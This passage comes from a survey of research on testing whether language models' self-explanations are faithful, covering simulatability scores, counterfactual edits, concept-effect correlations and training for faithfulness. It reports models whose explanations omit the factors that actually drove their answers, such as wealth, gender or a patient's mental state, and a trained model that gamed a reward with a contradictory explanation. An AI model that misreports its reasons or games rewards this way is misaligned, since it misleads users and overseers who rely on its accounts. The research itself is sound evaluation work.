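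In all three 2026 studies, self-explanations helped model observers on average, and the size of the benefit depended on the test conditions. The two studies that swapped explanations between models found that most of the benefit wasn't specific to the model that wrote the explanation. They disagree on whether chain of thought is more useful than an explanation written for the reader.

### Whether better prediction shows faithfulness

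Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. But an explanation can also help by giving the observer facts about the task, so a high score doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. In one of Hong and Roth's cases, the observer had to predict when a model would say the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which a careful reader could have noticed without the explanation. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would give no date.

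Explanations can also improve predictions by making observers less likely to expect a change that doesn't happen. In Mayne and colleagues' study, when the model kept its answer, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues treat this reduction as a correction of the observers' errors, but an explanation could have the same effect just by making the original answer sound firm, whatever the model's real reasons for it.

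They answer such objections mainly by comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models. General information and a firm tone should help prediction equally whichever model wrote the explanation, so the extra gain from a model's own explanation is better evidence of faithfulness than the full NSG. The rest of the gain can't settle whether the explanations are faithful, because it could come from general information and tone, or from two models deciding in the same way and describing it equally well. Hong and Roth are more cautious and state that their results don't show self-explanations to be faithful.

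A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a list of all the numbers inside a model, which would be perfectly faithful but useless to a human observer. NSG also can't test whether a statement of uncertainty is honest, because it compares single answers. For example, GPT-5.2 explained that its choice was arbitrary in a dilemma with five deaths either way. Mayne and colleagues suggest asking both the model and the observer several times and comparing the spread of their answers. Anthropic does something similar in a 2026 project that uses simulatability to judge explanations of unexpected model behaviour, measuring the effect of each change to a prompt over 30 responses.

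The score also depends on which changed questions are used. If they differ too much from the original, the observer needs information about the model that the explanation doesn't give. Chen and colleagues describe a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. Its explanation doesn't show how it would answer if asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to change. Software that edits questions without checking that they are realistic can also produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

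Mayne and colleagues reply that they drew the changed questions from real records and kept them close to the originals. The questions are therefore realistic, but they aren't necessarily the ones a particular user cares about. Chen and colleagues think users and developers should choose the questions for their own purposes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, go further and value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. For the driver, that decision might be whether to rely on the model's advice about the next bridge.

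Short descriptions with two possible answers are also a narrow test. To address this, Mayne and colleagues ran an extra experiment on written questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was positive but only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main study. The method therefore works on other kinds of question, but the larger gains from the main study may not carry over to them. Long answers are even harder to test, because an observer can't be expected to predict their exact wording.

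Changing two features at once also makes it hard to tell which one affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her managerial job as the main reason. When the description changed to a divorced Black woman with the same job, the prediction changed to "no". The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered. But we can't tell from this pair of questions whether that was race, marital status or the combination.

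## Testing whether the reasons a model gives affected its answer

A self-explanation is a causal claim about the model. "I said the bridge because it loses heat from below" implies that the model would have been less likely to say "the bridge" without that heat loss. The explanation mentions no other factor, so it also suggests that others, such as the order of the options, mattered little. An evaluator can test both claims by changing one thing in the question and asking again.

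Simulation tests, such as those scored with Normalized Simulatability Gain, also change the question and measure how well an observer predicts the model's new answer. An evaluator can instead compare what changed the answer with what the explanation cites, without using an observer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, with a few words about each candidate's skills and personality. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If gender had made no difference, GPT-3.5 would still have preferred the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and still never mentioned gender.

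### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced a simple form of this test. The evaluator inserts a word or phrase into the question. If the answer changes, and the model would otherwise have repeated its first answer, the insertion affected the answer. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the insertion.

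Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate this test with an invented question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to help. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. Its explanation for the new answer passes if it mentions the secrecy and fails if it still describes Jordan as generous.

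Failing the test shows that the explanation left out a cause, but passing shows much less, because a model that repeats the whole question in its explanation will always mention the inserted word. The test also doesn't count insertions that leave the answer unchanged, although an explanation that cites one of them as a cause is wrong. Matton and colleagues add that the test evaluates the explanation given for the altered question, which may be more or less faithful than the one given for the original.

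Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, refined the test by using the size of the shift in probability. They include every insertion, whether or not the answer changes, and calculate the correlation between how far it shifts the probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. These invented results show the difference for four questions with two possible answers:

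| Question | Probability of the original answer, before and after | Does the answer change? | Size of shift | Does the explanation mention the word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95%, then 55% | No | 40 points | Yes |
| 2 | 51%, then 49% | Yes | 2 points | No |
| 3 | 90%, then 88% | No | 2 points | No |
| 4 | 80%, then 20% | Yes | 60 points | Yes |

The simple test uses only questions 2 and 4, and the explanations pass one of the two. But the inserted word barely mattered in question 2, and the test leaves out question 1, where the word mattered a lot and the explanation mentioned it. The correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word is 0.96, which better reflects how well these explanations track what influenced the model.

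### Comparing what affects the answer with what the model cites

An inserted word tests only one influence, which the evaluator has added. Matton and colleagues test the influences already in the question. They work with concepts, such as the candidates' ages, because explanations usually refer to ideas instead of single words. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in the question and suggests other values for each.
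2. GPT-4o writes counterfactual inputs. Each one removes or changes one concept and leaves the rest of the question alone.
3. The tested model answers the original question and each changed version 50 times. The researchers use these answers to estimate how much each concept affects the model's choice.
4. GPT-4o reads the model's explanations and judges which concepts each one presents as an influence. This shows how often the explanations cite each concept.
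5. The researchers calculate the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to cite the less influential concepts.

The effect in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

Effect = sum over the possible answers of P(new) × ln[P(new) / P(old)]

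Suppose a change lowers the chance of "bridge" from 90% to 60% and raises the chance of "road" from 10% to 40%. The effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) = 0.31. If the probabilities stay the same, the effect is 0. When a concept has several changed versions, the researchers average their effects.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect, so the researchers use a statistical model that combines information across questions to make the estimates steadier. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size throughout the dataset. The estimates will be less accurate where that isn't true.

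### A case with three concepts

One of the questions describes two men who signed up to help with a library bake sale. One, described as low-income, was asking someone to help him measure, and the other, described as rich, was checking the oven's temperature a second time. The question is who is generally incompetent, and the options are the rich man, the low-income man and "undetermined". It has three concepts:

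| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect, citation rate | GPT-4o: effect, citation rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect, citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Published faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers. They never cited the men's wealth, which had by far the largest effect. The correlation for GPT-4o works out as follows:

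1. The effects average 0.233, so they differ from their average by −0.203, −0.203 and 0.407.
2. The citation rates average 0.333, so they differ from theirs by 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333.
3. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the results gives −0.136 + 0.068 − 0.136, or about −0.203.
4. The squared differences add up to 0.248 for the effects and 0.667 for the citation rates. Dividing −0.203 by √(0.248 × 0.667) gives −0.50.

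The published score is −0.34 because the researchers also combine information across questions when they estimate the correlation. This pulls each question's score towards the model's overall score, which was 0.56 for GPT-4o. The adjusted score is still very uncertain because there are only three concepts. Its 90% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model is right) runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

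As the other two scores show, an evaluator should look at the individual concepts as well as the correlation. GPT-3.5 got the highest score even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had the second-largest effect on its answers. Claude's three effects are identical to two decimal places, so its score of 0.45 depends on tiny differences between them. When nothing in the question has much effect on the answer, an evaluator can learn little about the explanation from the correlation.

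### What the explanations left out

Matton and colleagues tested the three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes, including the bake sale question, and on 30 medical exam questions about patients. These are the overall scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
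| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the highest score on both sets. The intervals overlap too much to be confident of the ranking, and all three models are now out of date, so the specific omissions the method exposed are more useful than the ranking.

On the social bias questions, the two GPT models consistently cited what people were doing and left out their social identity, regardless of which had actually affected the answer. These explanations hid two kinds of influence. In the bake sale question, all three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models said this was because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. His action was as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't fully explain the earlier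 answer. Matton and colleagues think safety training had made the models reluctant to judge people when a question mentions social identity. This is plausible, but the experiment shows only that mentioning wealth mattered, not why.

The other hidden influence was social bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, both GPT models became more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich, and for GPT-3.5 the probability more than doubled. This bias runs against the usual stereotype, though the researchers also found examples that matched stereotypes. Hidden safety effects were more common in GPT-4o and hidden bias was more common in GPT-3.5, so the model with the best score may have had the more harmful omissions. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful.

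One of the medical questions was about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, and never cited her mental state on arrival at the hospital, which had an effect of 0.32. A doctor who read them would be misled about which evidence most affected the answer.

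These experiments relied heavily on GPT-4o, including to write the changed questions and identify what the explanations cited. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes made mistakes, and it was also one of the models tested. The prompts asked for a chain of thought, so the results may not apply to explanations that users request after the answer.

### Contradicting the explanation

Many explanations cite facts that aren't in the question. The driver's question doesn't mention heat, for example, so an evaluator can't test the model's explanation by deleting the words about heat. The evaluator can instead add the opposite of the explanation to the question and ask again.

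*FaithLM* (2024) illustrates this with a question about whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The evaluator then puts "similar poles pull each other closer" before the question. If the model changes its answer to "yes", the explanation counts as faithful.

The result shows that the model responds to a supplied statement about magnetic poles, but not that it relied on such a statement when it first answered. Suppose a model says "the bridge" only because it has often seen the road sign "bridge freezes before road", then gives heat loss as its reason. If the evaluator adds that bridges hold their heat better than roads, the model may switch to "the road", and its unfaithful explanation will pass the test. Conversely, a model that does rely on heat loss may recognise the added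 statement as false and keep its answer, so its faithful explanation will fail.

*FaithLM* also uses the test to improve explanations. A second model (GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 2) explains the answers of a smaller one (Vicuna-7B or Phi-2), so these aren't strictly self-explanations. The second model then rewrites each explanation for up to 20 rounds to raise its score, and stops if contradicting the explanation changes the smaller model's answer. Scores rose on all three datasets. But rewriting for a high score could favour statements that explain nothing and still tend to change a model's answer when reversed. For example, "The correct answer is the bridge" would probably score well, since a model told that the correct answer isn't the bridge may well choose a different one.

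Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, use a related test. The evaluator edits the model's explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then asks the question again in a new session with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the new answer. This test has the same weakness, because a model that follows any explanation in its context will pass easily.

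### When tests disagree

Dhaini and colleagues compared their editing test with a second measure, which averages three checks:

- whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions that it has written about it;
- whether the model's answer changes after it rewrites the explanation to support a different answer;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the researchers remove keywords from the question.

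Across six datasets and four models, the two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations. This is surprising because the second check is very similar to the editing test.

Some of the conflict may come from how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. On each dataset, they counted only the top quarter of explanations on the second measure as faithful. If three-quarters of the same explanations passed the editing test, the verdicts would conflict on at least half of them, even if both measures ranked the explanations identically. But if half passed, two unrelated measures would produce a conflict rate of 50%.

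The explanations were also unusual, because the study drew its examples from questions that a model had got wrong, then had the model explain the correct answer. These weren't accounts of what had produced the model's own answer, so it is unclear what it means to judge them "faithful". Even so, Dhaini and colleagues sensibly advise, based on the comparison, that nobody should treat a single measure as the truth about whether an explanation is faithful.

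Different tests can also rank models differently. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of the model Tulu 2 to explain their answers in three styles. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative, the explanations could be:

- listing: the most important word, "hate";
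- blanking: "I [blank] waking up early";
- editing: "I love waking up early", a version that should change the model's answer.

An explanation passes if the model's answer changes when the researchers ask again with the listed word removed, or with the blanked or edited sentence. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model did slightly better at listing (a 20% pass rate, compared with 18% for the larger one). The larger model did better at blanking (32% compared with 24%) and much better at editing (24% compared with 8%), so the listing test alone would have led to the wrong choice of model for those two styles.

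Separate studies don't settle whether newer models explain themselves more faithfully. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in the study by Matton and colleagues, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 in the 2023 simulation study by Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and model versions, so the difference may not come from the tests. Sun's 2026 thesis includes a framework for checking how reliable faithfulness measures are, but only for chains of thought.

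### Training models to give more faithful explanations

If software can score faithfulness, developers can also use the scores to train models. The main difficulty is finding good training examples, because a faithful explanation of one model's answer may be unfaithful for another model.

Doi and colleagues made training examples from each model's own behaviour. They blanked out one word at a time to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then wrote an explanation around that word in each of the three styles and trained the models to imitate these explanations.

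Pass rates rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. On a set of social media posts labelled positive or negative, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for listing and from 30% to 60% for editing. Training the models on correct answers to the same tasks, without explanations, mostly didn't help.

The 26% pass rate for listing was close to the best the model could have done. With only two possible answers, the word whose removal most reduces the answer's probability is also the one whose removal is most likely to change the answer. The researchers had used these words to build the training examples, yet removing them changed the larger model's answer only about 30% of the time. Most posts probably contain several words that support the same answer, so removing one isn't enough. A failure on this test therefore doesn't show that the listed word had no influence.

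The improvement carried over reliably to new tasks only for listing. Models that learned to list words for the social media posts also got better at listing words for SNLI and news topics, though the gains were smaller. Learning one style often improved the others. For example, learning to list words for the social media posts made the larger model better at blanking and editing. This suggests the models learned something more general than a format, although all three styles depend on finding the same influential word.

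Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They added text to each question, either a single word, such as "smilingly", or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned added text that had changed the answer, or if it left out added text that hadn't.

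They measured the result with a yes-or-no version of Siegel and colleagues' correlation, which uses the same formula as the Matthews correlation coefficient. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 30 of those and 10 of the others, the score is 0.41. A model can't get a good score by mentioning every insertion, because its mentions would then be unrelated to which insertions changed its answers.

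The table gives scores before and after training. In each row, the test used the same kind of insertion as the training.

| Model and type of insertion | New questions from the training datasets | Datasets not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, single words | 0.05, then 0.54 | −0.07, then 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, single words | 0.21, then 0.40 | 0.07, then 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04, then 0.66 | 0.01, then 0.25 |
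| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.06, then 0.61 | 0.05, then 0.69 |

Training worked well on familiar datasets. On new ones, it helped with opinions, especially for Qwen3, but scores for single words stayed close to zero. Cheah and colleagues call the improvement on new datasets consistent, but their results for single words don't support that.

In their detailed results, Llama scored 0.057 on opinions after training on single words, barely above the 0.038 it scored before training. They cite a score of 0.178 as evidence that this training generalized to opinions, but the detailed results list that score for the reverse case, in which Llama trained on opinions and was tested on single words. There is therefore little evidence that learning to disclose one kind of influence helps a model disclose the other.

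Training on opinions may have worked better because a model can follow a simple rule. When a question includes "My teacher believes the answer is A" and the model has answered A, the opinion has probably influenced it. The model can learn to mention the teacher in these cases just by comparing its answer with the question, a shortcut that doesn't exist for a word like "smilingly". Users would still benefit from the disclosure, but the model wouldn't need any information about how it reached its answer.

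The reward also depended only on whether the explanation contained the inserted word. In one example, a trained model answered that Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to make sure they were accurate. Its explanation was that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion. This contradicted the answer but earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially", the inserted word that had changed the answer.

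Cheah and colleagues also note that they identified the influential insertions before training, even though training changes a model's answers as well as its explanations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that moved towards the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention something irrelevant but may leave out context a reader needs.

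### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

In July 2026, an opinion paper challenged the tests themselves. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because they rest on assumptions that language models violate. They have four main objections:

- A model can give different answers and explanations when someone repeats exactly the same question.
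- Tiny edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, so a changed answer may have little to do with the meaning of the edit.
- A model may ignore the question's details and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a text positive or negative after every emotional word has gone.
- Altered questions can be unnatural. A model may refuse to answer them, or respond to something odd in the wording.

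They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They use this mainly as a reason to doubt self-explanations, since a faithful explanation would have to be kept separate from the decision. It is also a problem for the tests. If a model says "the bridge" when it has to explain itself and "the road" when it doesn't, testing the first answer reveals little about the second.

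Asking for an explanation may itself change a model's answer. Evaluators can control for this by including the request in both the original and the changed question, so that it can't account for a difference between the answers. The result then applies to users who ask for an explanation along with the answer. For users who ask "why?" only after they have the answer, evaluators can also wait until then to ask, as Doi and colleagues did, so that the request can't affect the answer.

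A model's answers can vary when a question is repeated, which is a good reason not to rely on single responses, so Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. The effect of small wording changes is harder to rule out, but an evaluator can measure it by including edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. If swapping two candidates' genders changes the answer far more often than rewording does, the wording is unlikely to be the reason. If removing a comma does change the answer, the comma was one of its causes, and an explanation that cites only the candidates' skills is incomplete.

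Herrewijnen and colleagues partly answer the third objection themselves. They accept that if an answer stays the same without the words an explanation credits, this may be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The fourth objection is a reason to check altered questions before using them, or to take them from real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did with patient and employee records.

The hardest remaining objection is that causes can work together. Most tests change one thing at a time and assume that each part of the question contributes separately. In "I hate this awful phone", either "hate" or "awful" may be enough to make a model answer "negative". Removing only one of them would then leave the answer unchanged, so a test would wrongly indicate that neither had any influence. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing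 several at once. That takes many more questions, because ten concepts make 45 pairs. An evaluator would have to start with the reasons the explanation cites and the hidden influences that seem most likely.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to keep studying faithfulness and also to judge explanations by whether people can act on them. For example, a doctor could weigh a model's reasons as arguments before making a diagnosis. But they accept that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on having a way to detect one.

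## Testing a model's account of why it rejected an alternative

Some self-explanations are contrastive: they give a reason why the model didn't choose the foil. Suppose the driver's model gives this explanation: "I ruled out the road because you didn't say the ground beneath it was frozen." The driver can test this by adding that the ground is frozen and asking again. If the model still answers "the bridge", the missing fact alone didn't decide its answer.

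A model can also describe a change that would have led it to choose the foil, as in "I would have said the road if the bridge had been insulated." The driver can add that change to the question and check whether the model then says the road.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

Rastogi (2026), an independent researcher, tested reasons of the first kind in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, a single-author preprint from September. Each model read a question and four or six possible answers, each with a short profile. It chose one answer, then named another it had ruled out and said what was missing from that one's profile. The missing facts were mostly dates of birth or death, parents and film directors.

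Models seldom give contrastive reasons unless asked. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, they gave one 20.8% of the time unprompted and 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy hardly changed (68.4% and 68.2%). The models therefore gave most of these reasons only because they were asked, and may not have considered the rejected option before then.

About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An evaluator can find these errors just by reading the profile.

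When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it. One question was which film's director died later, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six films. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, was that "the profile does not mention the director's death". Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. When asked again, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

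The new sentence was false because Rastogi had taken it from another film's profile and swapped the title. It still tests the stated reason, because that reason was only that the information was missing.

The switch alone doesn't show that the missing fact mattered, since any added text might draw attention to that film. Rastogi therefore tried four edits, one at a time. They combined a relevant or an irrelevant sentence with the film the model had named or one it had never mentioned:

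| Added sentence | Added to *The Hole in the Wall* (named) | Added to *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) |
|---|---|---|
| The director died in 2010. | Switches to *The Hole in the Wall* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The film was the 39th season of a Chilean football league. | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* | Keeps *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The model also kept its choice when Rastogi repeated the question without an edit. In this case, the missing date does seem to have influenced the model. It was still a poor reason, because *The Hole in the Wall* isn't one of the two films in the question. Under Lipton's difference condition, a missing date explains the choice only if the chosen film's profile includes a date.

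### What the four edits showed

Rastogi tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered both four-option and six-option questions. The other three answered only four-option questions. This gave 1,264 usable cases.

The table compares the edits in pairs. In each cell, the first number is how many cases there were in which only the first edit made the model choose the edited option, and the second is how many there were in which only the second edit did. Bold results are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

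| Edits compared | First three models, four options | Other three models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant sentence, named option | **25 and 7** | 10 and 6 | 32 and 15 |
| Relevant and irrelevant sentence, unmentioned option | 17 and 6 | 13 and 4 | **22 and 5** |
| Named and unmentioned option, relevant sentence | 34 and 18 | 15 and 18 | **51 and 25** |
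| Named and unmentioned option, irrelevant sentence | 19 and 9 | 11 and 9 | **36 and 9** |

The main result is in the first row, where the counts of 25 and 7 give an odds ratio of 25 / 7 = 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26, corrected p = 0.021). Adding the missing fact therefore led the models to choose the alternative more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. But the two sentences had the same result in about 350 of roughly 380 cases, so the content of the added sentence rarely affected the choice.

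Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to compare the two sentences on an unmentioned option. If a model rejects films because they lack a date of death, adding the date should also help a film it never mentioned. With four options, the result was 17 and 6, which was significant before correction (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.24).

The correction is necessary because Rastogi made twelve comparisons. Even if none of the effects were real, twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time. The same comparison with six options remained significant after correction, but excluding Mistral 7B raised p to 0.30.

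The strongest effect came from irrelevant sentences rather than the missing fact. With six options, the model was much more likely to switch to an option when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to the one it had named than to one it hadn't mentioned (36 and 9, corrected p = 0.0008). This may be because the named option was often the model's second choice. Its average probability before any edit was 14%, compared with 6% for the unmentioned option, so a smaller increase might have been enough to cause a switch. Rastogi couldn't confirm this. Without testing irrelevant sentences, an evaluator would have credited the stated reason with some switches that almost any added text could have caused.

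The main result is also uncertain. The relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in fluency, and in the third of cases where their fluency was most alike, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant (p = 0.099). The result didn't replicate in the other three models, although the sample may have been too small to detect it. All three are closely related to Qwen, so the six models represent only about three independent families. None of the six is close to the strongest models of 2026.

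Even a clear result would have shown only that the missing fact affects the model's second decision. Rastogi accepts that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the first decision.

### How a parsing error changed the results

Rastogi used software instead of a model judge to read the answers. An early version recorded the rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. In the film example, after the irrelevant edit, the model opened by choosing *Nootrukku Nooru* and then repeated its complaint about *The Hole in the Wall*, but the software recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the model's choice.

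This error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four. It is particularly likely in this kind of test because the model often names both the option it rejects and the one it chooses. The corrected software gave the same results as a separate rule on all 10,038 responses.

Other faults remained. The rule for spotting complaints about missing parents, for example, looked for the letters "son", which also occur in "person" and "Johnson", and it misclassified 112 of 127 complaints. Rastogi used simple rules instead of a model judge partly to make the test easier to check, but simple rules also need checking.

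### Asking for the smallest change

Suppose a model rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high, and a doctor asks what would have changed the rating to low. The model's answer is a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is valid if the model rates the risk as low when given the patient's description with the changed blood pressure in a new session.

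The change should also be small. The driver's model might correctly predict that it would have chosen the road if the bridge had been inside a heated building, but this reveals little about which smaller changes would alter its answer.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties. The researchers gave seven models simple descriptions of people, houses and patients, and asked for yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of two to four features, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every case and find the smallest change that actually reversed a given answer.

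They measured the size of a change with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Houses in the study have four features, and the number of bedrooms runs from one to five, so adding two bedrooms gives a distance of (2/4) / 4 = 0.125. If one extra bedroom would have been enough, the smallest distance is 0.0625, and the excess distance is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.

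| Measure | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid changes to the income questions, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the smallest change, average over all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for o3: income, house prices, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the models could make any change, they usually made a large one. OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when asked how to raise a house's price above $1.5 million. This answer is valid but useless to someone who wants to know what kind of house the model would value at $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the changes were too small to affect the model's answer.

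The low excess distances in the last column cover only valid changes. About 40% of o3's changes were valid, and these probably came mostly from cases already close to the tipping point. The scores don't show how far the other 60% fell short.

Some models had trouble calculating the distances, but o3 identified the closest of four houses every time in a separate test, so arithmetic wasn't the whole problem. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The reasoning was about what some outside model would predict, not what the DeepSeek model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

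This is compatible with the 2026 simulation study, also led by Mayne, in which explanations helped observers predict a model's answers, because the two tasks are different. An explanation that cites a patient's high blood pressure can help an observer predict the answer for a much healthier patient, even if the model can't identify the exact reading at which its answer would change.

### How other studies compare

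Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on text. They covered six datasets, including imaginary decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and income predictions from census records. The edit sizes below are averages for the valid changes, as a percentage of the longer text:

| Model | Decisions: valid changes | Decisions: edit size | Income: valid changes | Income: edit size |
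|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 61% | 6% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 30% | 67% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84% | 14% | 53% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 23% | 100% | 14% |

The paper's first version states that smaller models tended to produce more valid changes. In this table, that is true of Mistral but not of Llama, and the smaller Gemma model rarely produced a usable change.

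Validity was lowest on school mathematics problems, in single digits for most models. In one case, the researchers asked Llama to revise a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and Llama's own solution gave 26. A failure like this may show poor arithmetic rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

The researchers also compared asking the changed question in a new session with leaving the earlier conversation in view, where the model could see which answer its change was supposed to produce. For Llama 3.3 70B, leaving the conversation in view raised validity from 67% to 99% on the income questions but lowered it from 90% to 77% on the imaginary decisions.

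Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found higher rates in large models. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to decide whether one text implies another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer. These are the results for the smallest and largest models in each family:

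| Model | Reviews: answer reversed | Reviews: edit size | Implication: answer reversed | Implication: edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 12% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 39% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 22% | 94% | 23% |

On average, doubling a model's size raised the rate by about 12 percentage points, but in the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, general ability had no clear relationship with performance. One likely reason is that reversing a film review takes little self-knowledge. If a model replaces "dull" with "engaging", almost any reader's verdict will change. But finding the age at which a model starts to predict a high income requires knowledge of that model.

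A small edit also isn't necessarily the smallest one that would work. In an example from the prompts, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, and the edited version replaces all three criticisms. Replacing one or two might have been enough, but Kalyvas and colleagues didn't search for the smallest edit that worked.

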